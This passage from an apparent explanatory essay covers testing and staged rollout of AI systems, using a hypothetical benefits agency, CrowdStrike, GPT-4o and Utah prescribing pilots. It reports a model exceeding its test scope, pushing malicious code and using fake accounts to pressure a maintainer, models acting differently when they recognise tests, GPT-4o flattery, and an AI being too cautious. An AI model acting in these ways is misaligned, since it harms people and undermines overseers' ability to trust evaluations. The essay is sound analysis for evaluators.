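The agency can get some of the same benefit by putting ordinary code around its language model. Suppose a short program blocks any accusation unless two official records contradict each other, as they do in 1 percent of claims. Staff can prove that the program works as intended, so the model cannot accuse the other 99 percent, whatever is wrong with it. The agency then tests the model on 10,000 claims with contradictory records, about as many as it receives in a year, and finds no false accusations. The limit on false accusations over 10,000,000 decisions falls from 3,000 to 30. However, the model also can't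 catch fraud that leaves no contradiction in the records.

### Asking the same question in different ways

Near-duplicate claims add little to a count of clean tests, but they help find unstable answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 leading AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

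The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across a family, their average fell to 86 percent. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent. Yet each of the five got at least one answer right in every family, so none of the families was too hard for them.

Most of this drop is what independent errors would produce, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time. If each model had instead failed every question in 3 percent of the families and none elsewhere, its consistency score would have stayed at 97 percent. The lower scores show that the errors were scattered across many families, so a tester who asked only one question from each would have missed most of the weak spots. These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because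 Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly for how surprising a failure would be.

This kind of test suits the benefits agency because it saves expert time. Staff can change a claimant's name, reorder the documents or rephrase the employer's letter without changing the right decision. If the model then decides two versions differently, at least one decision is wrong, and staff know this without anyone working out the right answer. They can run 10,000 claims in four versions each and examine only the claims with mixed decisions. They should include scanned payslips and forms, since 73 percent of the wrong answers in the Google study involved reading images. Giving the models more time to reason also helped much less with images than with text.

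A model can be consistent and still be wrong, though. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most models changed some of their answers when researchers reworded the questions, but the models that changed their answers least were often among the less accurate. MiDAS, which applied the same bad rules to everyone, would have done very well on a consistency test.

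### What the model is unable to do

Some failures are too serious to estimate by letting them happen, so AI developers also write safety arguments, which combine test results with reasoning about what a model could do and what would stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about *misalignment*, a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. These include that the models are unlikely to be very capable of doing harm covertly, that severe, widespread misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several other kinds of misalignment.

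*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check its evidence. Anthropic had the right to block their review but removed nothing from it.

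An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. A developer may therefore find out too late that its argument no longer holds.

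The benefits agency can make a similar argument, and it will last longer if the limit comes from the system around the model. For example, if the system lets the model recommend a fraud finding but gives it no means of seizing a tax refund, a more capable version won't be able to seize one either. But an upgrade could invalidate an argument that relies on the model being too simple to write a convincing but false case against someone.

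### When a model treats the test as a test

Nearly all the evidence described so far depends on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In the worst case that AISI (2026) describes, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

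Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often claimed, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would hurt real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning calls the situation simulated. This advice seems sound, because a model that wrongly concludes it is in a test could do the same in real use.

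The opposite problem, a model that behaves better because it recognises a test, is harder to detect. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the AISI scenario, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because they recognised the test.

Recognition of tests seems to be getting more common. The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of automated audit sessions, signs inside the model suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The figure was between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed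 the model's behaviour, or even whether the behaviour got better or worse.

Suppose the agency's model recognised 43 percent of its 10,000 tests and behaved well in those because it knew they were tests. Only the other 5,700 would then count, and the limit would rise from 3,000 false accusations to about 5,300. If it recognised mainly the difficult claims, where it was most likely to fail, the true number could be far higher. Recognition could also weaken several parts of a safety argument at once, because a model that hid both its abilities and its bad behaviour in tests would undermine the claim that it can do little harm as well as the claim that it behaves well. Anthropic lists among its report's limitations the possibility that its model recognises tests more often than the company believes.

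The agency is better placed than AISI to avoid this problem. AISI had to invent a setting in which a model could safely attack something, and invented settings tend to have gaps. The agency can test the model on real claims, with the same software and instructions it uses every day. It should move old dates forward, since a claim from 2019 would stand out. If it also writes artificial claims to cover rare work histories, it can mix them with similar real ones and ask the model, in a separate run, which are artificial. If the model can tell them apart, staff should rewrite the artificial claims before relying on the results.

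## What a staged rollout can catch

Some faults will survive every test that the benefits agency runs before release. If the agency moves all its claims to the model at once, those faults can affect every claimant from then on. In a *staged rollout*, the agency instead gives the model a small share of claims, compares its results with the caseworkers', and increases the share only while nothing looks wrong. This makes the model's first real decisions a further test and limits how many people a bad model can harm.

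### The parts of a rollout

The ride-hailing company Uber developed a system of this kind for changes to its apps. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, illustrate it with five stages of one day each:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the change | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Comparison group without it | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | none |
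| Everyone else, also without it | 98% | 90% | 60% | none | none |

A random draw determines who gets the change. Until the last day, the comparison group is the same size as the group with the change. If it instead included everyone without the change, it would shrink as the rollout went on, so most of its data would come from the early days and most of the other group's data from the later ones. A busy weekend could then look like an effect of the change.

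If an important measure gets significantly worse, the system alerts the developers, and they or the system turn the change off for everyone. The agency can turn its model off only if it still employs caseworkers to take back the claims. If it dismisses them when the model reaches 20 percent of claims, it will have nobody to take over when it discovers a fault at 50 percent.

Zhao and colleagues compare three ways of deciding when to increase the share. The simplest is to follow a timetable. The second is to make each stage large enough to detect a difference of a chosen size by a chosen date. The third is to make the next stage as large as possible while keeping the risk of exceeding a set amount of harm below a threshold.

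Suppose the agency accepts a 10 percent chance of more than 100 extra wrongful refusals. After 10,000 claims in each group, reviewers have found wrongful refusals in about 1 percent of both. The measured difference, m, is therefore zero, with a standard deviation, s, of about 0.14 percentage points. If the agency has no other information, there is a 10 percent chance that the true difference is more than 1.28 standard deviations above the measured one, so:

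Most claims the model may decide = 100 ÷ (m + 1.28s)

This allows about 55,000 claims in total. If the model had made ten more wrongful refusals than the caseworkers, the limit would be about 36,000. If the agency had seen no difference after 40,000 claims in each group, the limit would be about 111,000.

The Uber researchers tried all three methods on a week of real data, to which they added an artificial change of about 5 percent in one measure. Every method caught the change in at least 97 percent of trials, after an average of 44 to 58 hours, and raised false alarms in at most 1.5 percent of trials without the change. A faster timetable exceeded the limit on harm in 22 percent of trials, compared with 12 percent for a slower timetable and for the method that limits harm.

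A 5 percent change in that measure was about 3.5 percentage points. Few faults that large should get past the tests before release, so the agency would usually be looking for smaller faults and would need more claims to find them.

### Checking constantly without false alarms

An agency that wants to stop a rollout quickly will want to look at the results every day, but repeating an ordinary statistical test raises the chance of a false alarm. If a test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when used once, repeating it ten times as the data come in raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19 percent, and repeating it 100 times raises it to about 37 percent. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at the streaming company Netflix often repeated tests like this. It warns that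 developers who keep searching for faults that don't exist will stop trusting the alarms.

*Sequential tests*, which medical researchers have long used in clinical trials, avoid the problem. Suppose the agency knows that its caseworkers wrongly refuse 1 percent of claims and wants to stop the rollout if the model wrongly refuses 2 percent. The agency keeps a score that starts at 1. A wrongful refusal is twice as likely at a 2 percent rate as at a 1 percent rate, so each one doubles the score. Every other decision multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. The agency stops the rollout when the score reaches 20.

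If the model is really as good as the caseworkers, the average score stays at 1 however many claims it decides:

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

A score that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 20 at most one time in 20, because otherwise the average would be higher. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 percent, even if the agency checks after every claim for years. The score reaches 20 after an average of roughly 800 claims if the model wrongly refuses 2 percent of them, about 130 if it wrongly refuses 5 percent, and about ten if it wrongly refuses half.

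Uber's version compares two groups instead of assuming a known error rate, and it averages over many possible sizes of the difference. It also corrects for users who appear more than once. When Zhao and colleagues treated every session as independent, the test raised more false alarms than it should have. They fixed this by dividing users into ten sets and measuring how much the average changed when they left out each one in turn. The agency would need a similar correction for people who claim every few weeks.

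Averages can also hide a fault. Lindon and colleagues give the example of a new version that leaves the average delay before a film starts unchanged but makes some people, especially those with slow connections, wait much longer. Their test therefore compares the whole range of delays in the two groups. It ends when any remaining difference is almost certainly too small to matter, so that developers don't wait forever for a difference that may not exist.

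This method caught two faults in early trials on small groups, which engineers call canary tests. It took about 65 seconds to detect longer delays and about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped films from playing on several types of device. It detected the bug because successful starts were arriving less often than in the comparison group. The previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

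The second case suggests a check the agency could use. The comparison group showed how many films should have started, so nobody had to identify the ones that failed. Similarly, if the model refuses 12 percent of claims and caseworkers refuse 10 percent of a similar random group, staff know that something needs explaining before they check any decisions.

### What the first stage can show

Suppose the model has a fault that causes a false accusation once in 100,000 claims. A first stage of 100,000 claims would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one false accusation. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 300,000 claims. A full release to 10,000,000 claims would produce about 100 false accusations.

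| Failure probability | Chance of a failure in 10,000 decisions | In 100,000 | In 300,000 | Expected failures in 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 63% | 95% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10% | 26% | 10 |

If the agency stopped the model at the first false accusation and repaired the fault, it would prevent about 99 of the 100. But it would have to recognise that the first one was false, and by then the model would already have accused one innocent person.

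The agency would also have to wait, because a model given 10 percent of 1,000,000 claims a year would take a year to handle 100,000 and three years to handle 300,000. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them had asked one question a week, ChatGPT would have given 100,000 answers in about two minutes. A rollout can therefore find much rarer failures in a popular chatbot than in a benefits office, if somebody can tell when an answer is wrong.

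### Harm before the stop

A fault does harm while the agency gathers enough evidence to stop, and goes on doing harm until that evidence arrives. If n is the number of claims the test needs, r is the number of claims the model decides each day, and D is the number of days before anyone learns whether a decision was wrong:

Failures before the stop = p × (n + rD)

After a factory closes, for example, the wage-spreading rule might start to cause one wrongful refusal in 50 claims, on top of the 1 percent the agency expects. The sequential test described above would need about 300 claims to detect this. D is 1 if staff review every refusal within a day, but could be 60 if they wait for appeals.

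| Share of claims given to the model | Failures if errors surface after 1 day | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 39 |
| 10% | 11 | 335 |
| 100% | 61 | 3,294 |

The number of claims needed for the alarm is the same at every share. A small share helps because fewer people pass through the system while the agency waits to learn about earlier ones.

A staged rollout gives very little protection if it expands before errors have time to surface. If the agency followed the five-day timetable and relied on appeals, the model would decide every claim for eight weeks before the alarm. It would make about 3,230 of these wrongful refusals, almost as many as if the agency had released it to everyone on the first day. Each stage should therefore last longer than errors take to surface, or the agency should pay staff to find them sooner. At a 1 percent share, the model decides about 27 claims a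 day, so reviewing its refusals would be a small job.

### An update that went everywhere at once

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to software the company had released in February, in which one part expected 21 inputs but another supplied only 20.

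The mismatch did no harm as long as nothing examined the 21st input. All 12 cases in the automated tests accepted any value there, and so did the first few updates that customers received. The July 19 update was the first to check the 21st input for a particular value. The program tried to read that input, which did not exist, and the computer crashed.

CrowdStrike had tested the software and stress-tested the new feature with an earlier update. It also ran the faulty update through an automatic checker, but the checker was written on the assumption that the program would receive all 21 inputs. Nobody ran the update in the part of the program that would read it on customers' computers, and the company did not release such updates in stages.

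A first stage of a few hundred computers would very probably have exposed the fault, since a crash is immediate and hard to miss. A single test with a specific value in the 21st input would very probably have exposed it too. Five months of use had not revealed it because no earlier update had triggered it. An agency should therefore roll out in stages every change that can affect decisions, even if the model stays the same. A new table of wage limits or a reworded instruction to the model could trigger an existing fault.

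CrowdStrike now sends these updates to larger and larger groups of computers, with a waiting period at each stage, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. It also added checks that would have blocked the July update. But a crashed computer cannot simply download a correction. Ten days after the outage, the company reported that the number of Windows sensors online was about 99 percent of what it had been the week before the update.

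### When the first users like the fault

OpenAI tried an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on a small group before releasing it in April 2025. The updated model was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good before the release. The company also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI decided to release it.

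The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger or longer trial with the same measures might only have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and used the same kind of ratings to judge the trial, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well. OpenAI also blamed itself for giving too much weight to short-term feedback, since flattery that pleases users at first can harm them later.

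The benefits agency could make a similar mistake by judging its model on how quickly it closes cases or how few people appeal. A model that wrote discouraging letters would improve both measures. In Michigan, the amount of fraud found would have been just as misleading. The agency needs at least one measure that the model was not built to improve, such as how often the model's decisions match a caseworker's independent decisions on a random sample of claims.

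OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics are good, and that it may let volunteers try some versions early. It also concluded that no launch is small. A rollout to 1 percent of 500 million weekly users would reach about five million people.

Once OpenAI decided to act, one rollback restored the earlier version for everyone, much as one instruction had stopped MiDAS's automatic rulings. A company can repair driverless cars in the same way. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix minutes apart. According to Waymo, both had misjudged how the truck would move while another vehicle towed it backwards at an angle. The company corrected the software in its whole fleet over the following weeks and formally recalled all 444 cars in February 2024.

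### Two prescribing pilots in Utah

In October 2026, Utah let an AI system from the company Nolla Health begin to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. They then review the AI's decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient, and later check only a weekly sample. (The company's chief medical adviser gave a slightly different account in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, with about 500 further patients in the second stage.)

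If the physicians found no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below 3 percent after 100 patients and below 0.6 percent after 500. At a rate close to 0.6 percent, a service with 100,000 patients could still give about 600 of them the wrong treatment.

The adviser told KSL that the company had already tested the AI on more than 10,000 cases. If those tests were representative and produced no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 0.03 percent, and another 100 patients would hardly change it. The first stage is more useful for checking whether the tests resembled real use. If 5 percent of real patients sent photographs that confused the AI, physicians would have a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one such case among the first 100.

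Acne is a sensible choice for such a trial. The AI prescribes only treatments applied to the skin, and patients report their progress every week. Anyone who is not improving moves to a clinician. Many mistakes should therefore be noticed quickly and do little lasting damage.

In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Under the plan, physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the pharmacy receives them and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). If they found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate for each group would be 1.2 percent after 250 requests and 0.24 percent after 1,250. Counting each group separately makes sense because thousands of successful renewals of blood-pressure drugs reveal little about how well the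 AI renews asthma drugs.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases in the first five months, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. For the other 9 percent, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians accepted the renewal in 97 percent of cases.

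The 97 percent agreement rate overstates accuracy. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could only raise the rate. A fairer check would also send the second physician a random sample of the renewals that the first had approved. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun its own review.

When the AI referred a case to a physician instead of renewing the prescription, physicians thought it was too cautious 31 percent of the time. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more requests. That could make it more useful, but physicians would need to review approvals again for the new version.

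About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement between the AI and a physician, and none was above "minor-to-moderate". The state did not yet have good evidence of benefits because it had postponed measuring most of them until later stages.

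The pilot has also grown slowly. Fortune (2026) reported that Doctronic's founders said tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. Nonalgorithmic cites figures from the broadcaster KUER showing that the system received 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600. With so few requests spread over several groups of medicines, the pilot can rule out only fairly common errors.

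### Faults that a rollout misses

A rollout is a poor way to find irreversible failures. If a fault kills one patient in 100,000, there is a 63 percent chance that it will be detected in the first 100,000 cases, through at least one death. Developers have to look for such faults before release, or require a person's approval for any irreversible step, however well the early stages go.

A staged rollout can also miss slow harm, because a stage can end before the harm appears. A refused claimant may fall behind on rent for months before losing a home. If the model is better than the caseworkers, making every stage last a year would leave some claimants with worse decisions for longer. The agency can learn about some slow effects sooner by running the model on claims from several years ago and finding out what happened to the people it would have refused.

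Many people never report a mistake. In Michigan, some people never saw the accusation against them, so they could not contest it. If only one in ten falsely accused claimants complains, the agency has to process about 3,000,000 claims, instead of 300,000, for a 95 percent chance of hearing about a failure that occurs once in 100,000. Staff who review a random sample of decisions can find mistakes that nobody reports, but the sample has to be large if the mistakes are rare.

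Attackers are also likely to be missing from an early stage. Someone who finds wording that gets false claims approved gains little by using it while the model decides 1 percent of claims, and might lose the trick if staff noticed. After full release, the same person could use it thousands of times or sell it. Developers cannot predict this misuse from the failure rate among ordinary claimants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that outside specialists who deliberately tried to misuse the system in the Doctronic pilot found potential weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. This kind of testing belongs before release, when the developer can still fix a weakness before attackers exploit it.

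Harm to a small group can be hard to detect in overall results. Suppose a stage gives 10,000 claims to the model and 10,000 to caseworkers, who refuse 10 percent. Seasonal workers file 200 of the claims in each set, and a fault makes the model wrongly refuse one in 20 of theirs. This raises the model's overall refusal rate from 10 to 10.1 percent, but chance alone typically shifts the difference between the model's rate and the caseworkers' by about 0.4 percentage points.

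Looking at seasonal workers separately helps, but not enough. The model would refuse about 30 of their claims and the caseworkers about 20, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. With ten times as many claims, the figures would be 300 and 200, and the fault would be obvious. Instead of waiting for those claims to arrive, the agency can test the model on extra old claims from seasonal workers before release.

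A staged rollout can miss faults that appear only under certain conditions. A rollout in spring won't include the claims that follow a large closure in December, and a rollout in one city may not prepare the agency for another. Zhao and colleagues warn about the second problem, which arises when a company tests a feature in a couple of cities and then releases it in all of them. Staff can write test claims for such conditions before release.

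### The people who go first

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They had learned of it only after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* notes that the state had agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company as long as it kept to its contract, and that physician and pharmacist associations objected to AI making decisions about care.

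The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that patients were already receiving the normal standard of care, because a physician reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The state also kept the power to change or cancel the pilot.

In the first stage, both an AI and a physician checked each request, so the earliest patients may well have been safer than usual. The risk begins in the second stage, when physicians review renewals only after the AI has issued them. The ethical case for that stage therefore depends on the results of the first, but 250 requests in a group of medicines are too few to rule out an error rate of 1 percent.

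Patients in Utah at least choose to take part. They pay $4 for a renewal or $4.99 a month for the acne service, and they can still see a doctor. A person who has just lost a job cannot take a claim to another benefits agency. The agency could ask for volunteers, but people who volunteer may be more comfortable with computers or have simpler claims, so the agency would learn less about everyone else.

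Choosing the first group at random is fairer and more informative, although it puts some people at risk without their consent. A full release would also expose these people to the model, probably with less monitoring. But later claimants benefit from fixes to errors that harmed the first group, so the first group deserves something in return. The agency could tell them that a model is deciding their claims and let them ask for a caseworker instead. If few of them did so, the group would stay nearly random.

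It should also draw a new group for every version of the model, so that the same people don't receive every untested update.

The agency also has a duty to the comparison group, who will face avoidable mistakes while they wait for the model if it proves clearly better. A sequential test lets the agency act on that evidence as soon as it is strong enough. Until then, a caseworker can check each of the model's refusals before it takes effect. If the model refuses a tenth of claims, the caseworker would have about three refusals a day to check at the 1 percent stage.

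## Who pays for testing and who bears the errors

So far the benefits agency has weighed the cost of testing against all the harm that wrong decisions do. But different people bear the cost and the harm. A company that sells the agency a model pays for much of the testing and earns nothing until it releases the model. The agency saves on salaries. Claimants lose money when the model wrongly refuses them, and they are not the company's customers. How much the company tests will depend on how much of the claimants' loss it has to bear itself through lost sales, lawsuits or regulation.

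### Selling first and fixing later

In *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), Arora, Caulkins and Telang model a company that decides when to release a program and how much to spend repairing it afterwards. A patch, or correction to copies already in use, costs about as much to develop for a thousand customers as for a million, so a company with a larger market has more reason to release a program early with more bugs and patch it later.

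For example, removing a fault before release might delay a program by a week, while patching it later would cost the company an extra $200,000. Each customer gains $1 from having the program a week sooner and loses 20 cents to the fault before the patch arrives. Early release is worth 80 cents per customer, which covers the cost of the patch if there are more than 250,000 customers. If the product were a kettle and recalling each one cost 50 cents, early release would be worth 30 cents per customer no matter how many the company sold. This is why market size affects the quality of software in the model but not the quality of physical goods.

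This differs from the earlier finding that a model should get more testing when it will make more decisions, because that calculation assumed that a fault missed in testing would go on doing harm for all N decisions. Here, a quick patch limits the harm to the decisions made before the patch arrives. If the fault cost each customer $1.20 in that time instead of 20 cents, early release would lose 20 cents per customer, and a larger market would increase the total loss.

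Arora, Caulkins and Telang also find that a monopolist releases its program later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because the monopolist cannot charge every customer the full value of having the program sooner, so it has too little reason to hurry. In an earlier version of the paper, Arora and colleagues (2003) add a competitor and find that the company with the more valuable product releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its program has more bugs at first, but the company spends more on patches.

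Customers also bear a cost when they have to install patches. *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) describes an audit of one city's computers after a security incident, which found 1,500 to 2,000 vulnerabilities, some almost a year old. It also cites a proposal to make sellers pay users' costs of installing patches. A company that runs its AI model on its own servers can replace the model for everyone at once, so its customers have nothing to install. According to *Patching the Cloud*, such a company also bears a larger share of the costs of defects than one whose customers run the software themselves.

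### When the people harmed are not customers

The monopolist in this model tests too much because it loses sales if its customers dislike the bugs. We can put the seller's own gains and losses into the earlier release-time formula to see what happens when other people bear the harm. With 100 million decisions, each week of delay cost everyone a combined $1 million, and the best testing time was 9.1 weeks. Suppose the seller receives half the gain from earlier release and pays for all the testing.

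| Share of the harm the seller bears | Testing time it chooses | Faults left | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.4 weeks | 0.1 | $12.0 million |
| 10 percent | 5.8 weeks | 1.1 | $17.1 million |
| 1 percent | 1.2 weeks | 11 | $111 million |
| Best for everyone | 9.1 weeks | 0.2 | $11.7 million |

A seller that bears all the harm tests for too long, as the monopolist does, but this adds only about $300,000 to the total cost. A seller that bears 1 percent of the harm tests too little, which adds almost $100 million. The benefits agency should therefore worry much more about too little testing than about too much, since its claimants cannot go elsewhere.

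The agency could make the seller pay for the harm by charging it $2,000 for every wrongful refusal, but it may have trouble getting a seller to agree. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Other developers offer similar terms, although several protect customers against copyright and other intellectual-property claims. If the agency paid $500,000 a year for a model that wrongly refused 10,000 people, the seller would owe at most 2.5 percent of the $20 million in harm under such a limit.

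CSIS partly defends these limits because developers cannot yet estimate how much they might have to pay. It also reports that large customers accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a few companies sell the most advanced models.

Releasing early and repairing later also makes less sense when errors are irreversible. A patch protects later claimants but doesn't help someone who has already been evicted because of the model's error. A larger market lowers the patch's cost per customer, but it also increases the number of people harmed before the patch is ready.

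### Users as unpaid testers

Early release also appeals to a seller because its customers find faults for it. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, model a company that stops looking for faults when it releases a program and relies on reports from users. The chance that someone soon finds a given fault rises with the number of users, the share of them who send reports, and how much each user's use of the program reveals.

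Error reports can be very useful. Microsoft said in 2002 that they had helped it eliminate more than half of all errors in Office XP. By 2010, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day.

More reports do not always justify an earlier release. The company has to process them, and users who run into bugs think less of it. August and Niculescu assume that this loss of goodwill grows with both the number of bugs and the number of users, so the company loses less goodwill over a bug found early, when few people have the program. When new features lead users to report more about each part of the program, a company with poor development methods should release later if processing reports is expensive compared with losing goodwill. Such companies have more bugs to fix. In data that August and Niculescu cite, organisations with the least mature methods had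 7.5 defects per thousand lines of code, compared with about one for those with the most mature.

The seller of a benefits model would get far less help from users in finding errors. A program can report its own crash, but a wrongful refusal looks like any other refusal. The seller may have only one customer, the agency, which hears mainly from people who appeal. The agency could help by sending the seller every decision that a caseworker or judge overturns, with personal details removed. The contract should also specify who pays to investigate these cases, because the seller may otherwise have little reason to do so.

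### Damages larger than the seller can pay

Even a seller that is liable for all the harm can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a seller has $50 million in assets, and there is a 1 percent chance that its model has a fault that will do $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the seller expects to pay only 1 percent of $50 million, or $500,000. It would therefore not spend $600,000 on a test certain to find the fault, although the test would be worth $10 million to society as a whole.

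Shavell (2005) explains that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might do take too little care and engage in risky activities too often. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court cannot take money the defendant does not have. One remedy is to require a minimum amount of assets, but this may exclude some people whose activity would do more good than harm. For AI, such a requirement could also leave fewer sellers, so more decisions would depend on each model.

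A company with few assets has little reason to buy insurance against the harm it causes. In an example from *The judgment proof problem* (Shavell, 1986), someone with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm. For that person, 70% of the premium for full insurance would cover the $70,000 they couldn't have paid anyway. A government could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell warns that insured people may take even less care if the insurer can't properly check what they do.

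### Why insurers can pool separate losses but not shared ones

Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year because of an AI error. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 losses, costing $100 million, with a standard deviation of $10 million. If it collects $10,000 from each company and keeps another $30 million in reserve, it can almost always pay the claims.

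If all the companies use the same model and a single fault would affect every one of them, the average loss is still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. To be sure of paying, it needs $9.9 billion in reserve, compared with $30 million if the losses were independent. If investors want 5 percent a year for putting that money at risk, each company has to pay an extra $49,500 a year instead of $150.

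The insurer could instead limit its total payment for one fault to $130 million. Each company would then receive $13,000 towards its $1 million loss.

The same problem affects the seller with $50 million. If 1,000 sellers each had $50,000 and an independent 1 percent chance of doing $1 million of harm, none could pay for its own failure. Together, they could put $50 million into a common fund, which would easily cover the ten or so failures they should expect. A seller whose single model carries all the risk has nobody to share it with. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made a similar comparison in 2025, saying that insurers could handle one loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims at once, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

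### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Most existing business insurance policies do not mention AI, and CSIS reports that people generally read them as covering it. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that some large insurers wanted to change this. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also asked regulators to approve an exclusion, but said it had no plans to use it.

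The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, has also introduced three optional AI exclusions. According to the insurance-law blog Policyholder Pulse, the broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and some other harms from generative AI, which produces text or images. It took effect on January 1, 2026. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests by subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI-related damage, according to CSIS, citing The Information. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) described growing interest in the three standard exclusions.

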